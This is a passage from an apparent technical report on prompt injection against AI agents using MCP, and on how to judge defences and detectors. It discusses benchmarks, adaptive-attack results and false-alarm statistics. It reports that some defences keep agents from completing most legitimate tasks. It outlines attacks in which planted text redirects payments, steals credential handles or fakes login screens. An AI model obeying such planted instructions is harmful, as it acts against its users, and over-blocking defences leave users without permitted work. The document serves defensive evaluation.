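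Handles also give server developers more to check. They appear in conversations and logs, where other people or agents might read them. MCP's security guidance forbids servers from accepting a handle as proof of identity, and recommends tying each handle to the user whose login the server has verified. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* points out that the old guidance had nearly the same rule for session identifiers. The risk is easier to miss with a handle because it looks like an ordinary basket number, whereas session identifiers were part of the protocol, where developers expected security problems. The Agentic AI Foundation likewise warns that the new design puts more responsibility on the people who write tools.

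Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that an attacker could use prompt injection to obtain a handle and use it as a valid credential. The warning is fair for servers that don't check the user's identity on every call, but it overstates the risk for those that do, because a stolen handle is useless there without the user's login. Some servers have no user accounts, so anyone who holds a handle can use it. For these, Alexander recommends long random handles that expire.

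The revision allows a server to ask the user a question only while handling a request from the client, a limit that the November version recommended but did not require. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate, every such question can now be traced to something the user or the agent started. Servers can also supply interactive screens, which the client must run in a sandboxed frame. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri warn in *The New MCP Specification* that a compromised screen could still show a fake password request inside the frame.

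Companies can also enforce rules at a gateway, a program through which all their MCP traffic passes. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, each request to a remote server now names its method and tool in headers, so a gateway can allow or refuse the request without reading the rest. In the example, a gateway could use the tool's name to block all email, but it couldn't use that name to tell the colleague from the attacker.

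The gateway could make that distinction from the headers only if they also included the recipient's address. The revision allows this, but the server's developer has to set it up, and the server has to reject requests whose headers and body don't match. Zavodchik and colleagues caution that every proxy and logging system along the way can read anything copied into a header. A company might accept that for an email address but is unlikely to accept it for the email's contents, so the gateway would still let through a private file sent to an approved recipient.

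## Judging whether a detector or defence works

Most results so far come from the people who built the defence being tested, and many come from the same benchmark, AgentDojo. How well these results apply to a real agent depends on what the benchmark measures and how strong its attacks are.

### What AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the chat program Slack. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, and later versions have over 900. Each case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The user might ask the agent to pay a bill in which the attacker has planted an instruction to send money to someone else. After the run, a fixed program inspects the simulated environment, such as the bank account, to see whether the attacker succeeded, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks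 in Agentic Environments* (2026).

Testers usually report the attack success rate and the share of user tasks the agent completes, both with and without an attack. Task completion matters because a defence could stop every attack by preventing the agent from doing anything. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29.9 per cent of its tasks without an attack. With Progent, 24 attacks succeeded (3.8 per cent) and the agent completed 60.8 per cent of its tasks. A company might prefer CaMeL for an agent that moves money, but probably not for one that books meeting rooms.

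A fixed check gives the same answer every time, but it looks for one exact outcome, so an attack that does most of its intended damage may count as a failed attack. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* for judging the whole run instead of the final state. That would probably require a language model as the judge, which would bring back the errors that fixed checks avoid.

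*InjecAgent* (2024) is a simpler test, with over 1,000 cases that each cover one step. The agent receives a prepared tool result with planted text, and the test checks whether its next tool call is the one the attacker wanted. InjecAgent doesn't measure task success, so a program that refused every call would get a perfect score.

### Unsafe actions, flows and injection points

InjecAgent labels unsafe actions, TaintBench labels flows from a source to a sink, and AgentTracer labels injection points. A program can do well on one and badly on another.

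An agent can do something unsafe without any attack. ToolEmu, another benchmark of unsafe actions, has 144 cases, but Cai and colleagues used only the 79 that resemble injections. The other 65 involve ambiguous or direct instructions from the user, so they don't test whether a program can trace outside text. A flow of outside text can also be harmless, as when an agent summarizes a web page at the user's request.

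The same program can therefore get very different scores. FIDES was nearly perfect on InjecAgent's unsafe actions but did about as well as chance on TaintBench's flows. In the AgentTracer comparison, NeuroTaint missed only 2 of the 100 attacks but usually couldn't find the planted text. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 98 per cent success rate without mentioning that weakness.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

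Wang and colleagues reviewed 78 papers and found that none of the five benchmarks they examined, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent, had tasks in which the agent must decide what to do from what it reads. They judged that 34 of 41 defences couldn't handle such tasks. Without these tasks, a benchmark favours defences that ignore outside text, because ignoring it doesn't lower their scores.

The review slightly overstates the problem with AgentDojo. An agent that pays a bill from a file has to read the amount and the payee. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan along the way. But the agent can plan the steps of the other 91 in advance, which suits a defence like CaMeL.

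AgentDyn, the benchmark that Li and colleagues built in response, has 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases involving shopping, GitHub and daily life. Every task requires the agent to change its plan and includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's prompt to log in first. The tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. The table shows some results with GPT-4o. DRIFT plans the task in advance but can approve later changes.

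| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt-Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PIGuard, Progent and CaMeL have low attack success rates on AgentDyn, but their agents did almost no work that an attacker could have hijacked. CaMeL's scores are zero because it fixes the plan at the start, and every AgentDyn task requires a new one. Real work presumably falls between AgentDojo, where 6 per cent of tasks require a new plan, and AgentDyn, where all of them do, so a company would need to know its own share of such tasks to predict how CaMeL would do.

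Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore instructions in outside data, had the best balance of usefulness and security on AgentDyn. It completed 55.0 per cent of tasks without an attack, and 9.0 per cent of attacks succeeded. However, AgentDyn uses the same fixed attack wording as AgentDojo, so it is mainly a harder test of usefulness. AgentDyn acknowledges that these attacks are weak against the latest models.

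Wang and colleagues also built a benchmark, AgentPI, which tests several ways an agent can depend on what it reads. With GPT-4o-mini, Progent and MELON stopped nearly all attacks that tried to make the agent use an unauthorised tool. They did much worse when the tool call itself looked legitimate but the planted text had supplied a false value, such as an account number, or a false fact that changed the agent's decision.

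Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on a similar benchmark, AgentLure. They hired four people to write its tasks and attacks, each of whom uses agents for more than 20 hours a week, which should make the cases more realistic. But adding more cases to a benchmark doesn't guarantee that it covers more kinds of attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies attacks along nine dimensions and finds combinations of properties that no existing benchmark includes.

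### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack uses wording that someone wrote before the test, often before the defence existed. An adaptive attacker designs the attack with the defence in mind and revises it when it fails. Fixed attacks take little effort to repeat and make comparisons easier, but a defence can do well on them by recognising their wording.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Under adaptive attack, the rate was above 90 per cent for ten of the twelve. PIGuard was the most resistant, at 71 per cent. The researchers measured DataSentinel differently, but they bypassed it in every case. The rate for Meta SecAlign rose from 2 per cent with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96 per cent with adaptive ones, so its good result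 on AgentDyn is weak evidence that it would stop a determined attacker. For MELON, the rate was 76 per cent when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 95 per cent when they knew exactly how it worked.

Human attackers did even better than automated attacks. The researchers ran a competition in which over 500 participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. An automated attack succeeded in 69 per cent of a selected subset of those scenarios.

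These rates were achieved by attackers with large computing budgets and many chances to improve their attacks, so a single attempt against the same defences would succeed much less often. The researchers also used different benchmarks for different defences and warn against ranking them by these results. Two of the twelve defences mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get the model to break its developer's rules. None enforces rules outside the model, as FIDES and Progent do.

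Attacks succeed more often when the attacker gets more attempts, even if the defence stays the same. Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. Newer models have overtaken Opus 4.5, but a report that gives only the single-attempt figure will still make a system look much safer than it is against an attacker who keeps trying.

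*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a more limited attacker, who could see only whether an attack had succeeded and had six rounds to improve it. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0 per cent for fixed attacks to 28.0 per cent. The rate against DRIFT rose from 2.6 to 6.4 per cent, while the rate against Progent didn't rise. Defences that restrict actions generally resisted the attacks better than those that filter text.

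The attacks' success rate also depended heavily on the user's request. Against PIGuard, 17.3 per cent of the adaptive attacks succeeded when the user specified the whole task, compared with 54.2 per cent when the user left the choice of action to outside text, such as a to-do list on a website. The same defence can therefore look better or worse depending on the mix of requests in a benchmark.

### An outside test of Progent

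Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, 2026) tested Progent with an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used AgentDojo's standard attack and a hand-written adaptive attack on the model that updates Progent's rules.

Progent cut the success rate of the standard attack from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. Under the standard attack, the agent completed 45.2 per cent of tasks without Progent and 27.1 per cent with it.

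The attack designed to beat the defence did worse than an ordinary one, which is odd. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. If so, the 2.6 per cent partly reflects a weak attack. The result also covers only one template, whereas the attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues could keep revising theirs. A stronger attacker might also look for ways to make the agent do harm with tools Progent already allows, which this test didn't cover.

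The small model is a problem because it may attempt an attack and fail. In the workspace part of the test, no attack succeeded even without a defence, which lowers every average. The model could achieve only three of the six attack goals there when asked for them directly. In the other two parts, banking and Slack, attacks succeeded about 39 per cent of the time without Progent, 6 per cent with it, and 4 per cent when the attack was adaptive. The small model also wrote Progent's rules, whereas Progent's developers had used GPT-4o for this.

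The researchers ran the whole test three times and got nearly the same results, but all three runs used the same 24 user tasks. The test is modest evidence in Progent's favour and fits with the AutoDojo results, but it doesn't show how Progent would do with a strong model and a persistent attacker.

### How many alarms would be real

On TaintBench, NeuroTaint found 93.5 per cent of the flows and wrongly flagged 16 of the 200 harmless scenarios, or 8 per cent. About 92 per cent of its alarms were right, but half of the benchmark's scenarios contain a flow. Suppose that only one case in 1,000 does. In 100,000 cases:

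- 100 would contain a flow, and NeuroTaint would find about 94 of them.
- 99,900 would be harmless, and NeuroTaint would flag about 7,992 of them.

About 94 of the 8,086 alarms, or 1.2 per cent, would be real, so someone who checked them in random order would read about 86 alarms for each real flow.

The false alarm rate might be lower in practice because the researchers deliberately chose some difficult harmless scenarios. In 20 of them, the agent's output resembled the source's text or was something the model could have written from general knowledge. These 20 produced 15 of the 16 false alarms, and the other 180 produced one. At one in 180, there would be about 555 false alarms in the 100,000 cases, and about 14 per cent of all alarms would be real. However, a single false alarm is very little evidence for estimating a rate.

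NeuroTaint would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,070 harmless cases for half of its alarms to be real. A benchmark with 200 harmless scenarios is too small to show whether any detector has a false alarm rate that low.

### What zero successful attacks means

No attack succeeded in 1,320 test episodes with APPA. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible, suppose that each attack succeeds with probability p. The chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

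p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 1,320, p is 0.0023, or 0.23 per cent. (Dividing 3 by n gives almost the same answer.) At that rate, an agent would obey about two of every 1,000 such attacks. The true limit for APPA is higher, because its episodes weren't fully independent.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) reports this kind of limit. Its defence, which checks whether the steps recorded in an agent's memory took place, let through none of 300 adaptive attacks. By a slightly more cautious formula, the attacks' true success rate could be as high as 1.3 per cent.

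Chance can also mislead researchers when they rerun a test. In *Twin Agent* (2026), an adaptive attack never succeeded when the researchers tested single steps, but it succeeded in 11 cases (4.7 per cent) when they ran whole tasks. They reran those 11 cases five times each, and the attack failed in all 55 runs. The paper reasonably attributes the original successes to randomness in the model. But 55 failed attacks are consistent with a success rate as high as 5.3 per cent, so they don't show that the attack no longer works.

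Running more trials can't set an upper limit on the success rate of attacks that the test didn't include. Meta SecAlign's 2 per cent attack success rate may have been accurate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

### What a credible report should state

A credible report should state what the attacker knew about the defence, what feedback they received, and how many attempts they had. If all the attacks were fixed in advance, the report should say so next to the attack success rate.

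An evaluation should also name the models and give the attack success rate on each without the defence. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so almost any defence tested on that model would look excellent. Li and colleagues focused on older models partly because the training data for newer ones probably includes the standard attack.

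Evaluators should report how many harmless cases they used to measure false alarms and describe those cases, because a detector that never flags a weather forecast may still flag a security bulletin. They should measure task success on tasks like the agent's real work, including some that require the agent to act on what it reads.

Figures for a defence's model calls and running time are easy to misread. In the test by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. In the test by Wang and colleagues, it took 21 per cent less time than an undefended agent, but only because it often stopped before finishing the task. Evaluations should therefore report both measures per completed task as well as per run.

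Finally, it also matters who ran the test and what they sell or have built. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools based on the same approach as Progent. Several of the researchers who ran the AutoDojo test also developed ROPE, one of the defences that held up best in it. These connections don't make the results wrong, but a test by a team with no stake in the defence would be more convincing, especially if that team tried hard to break it.
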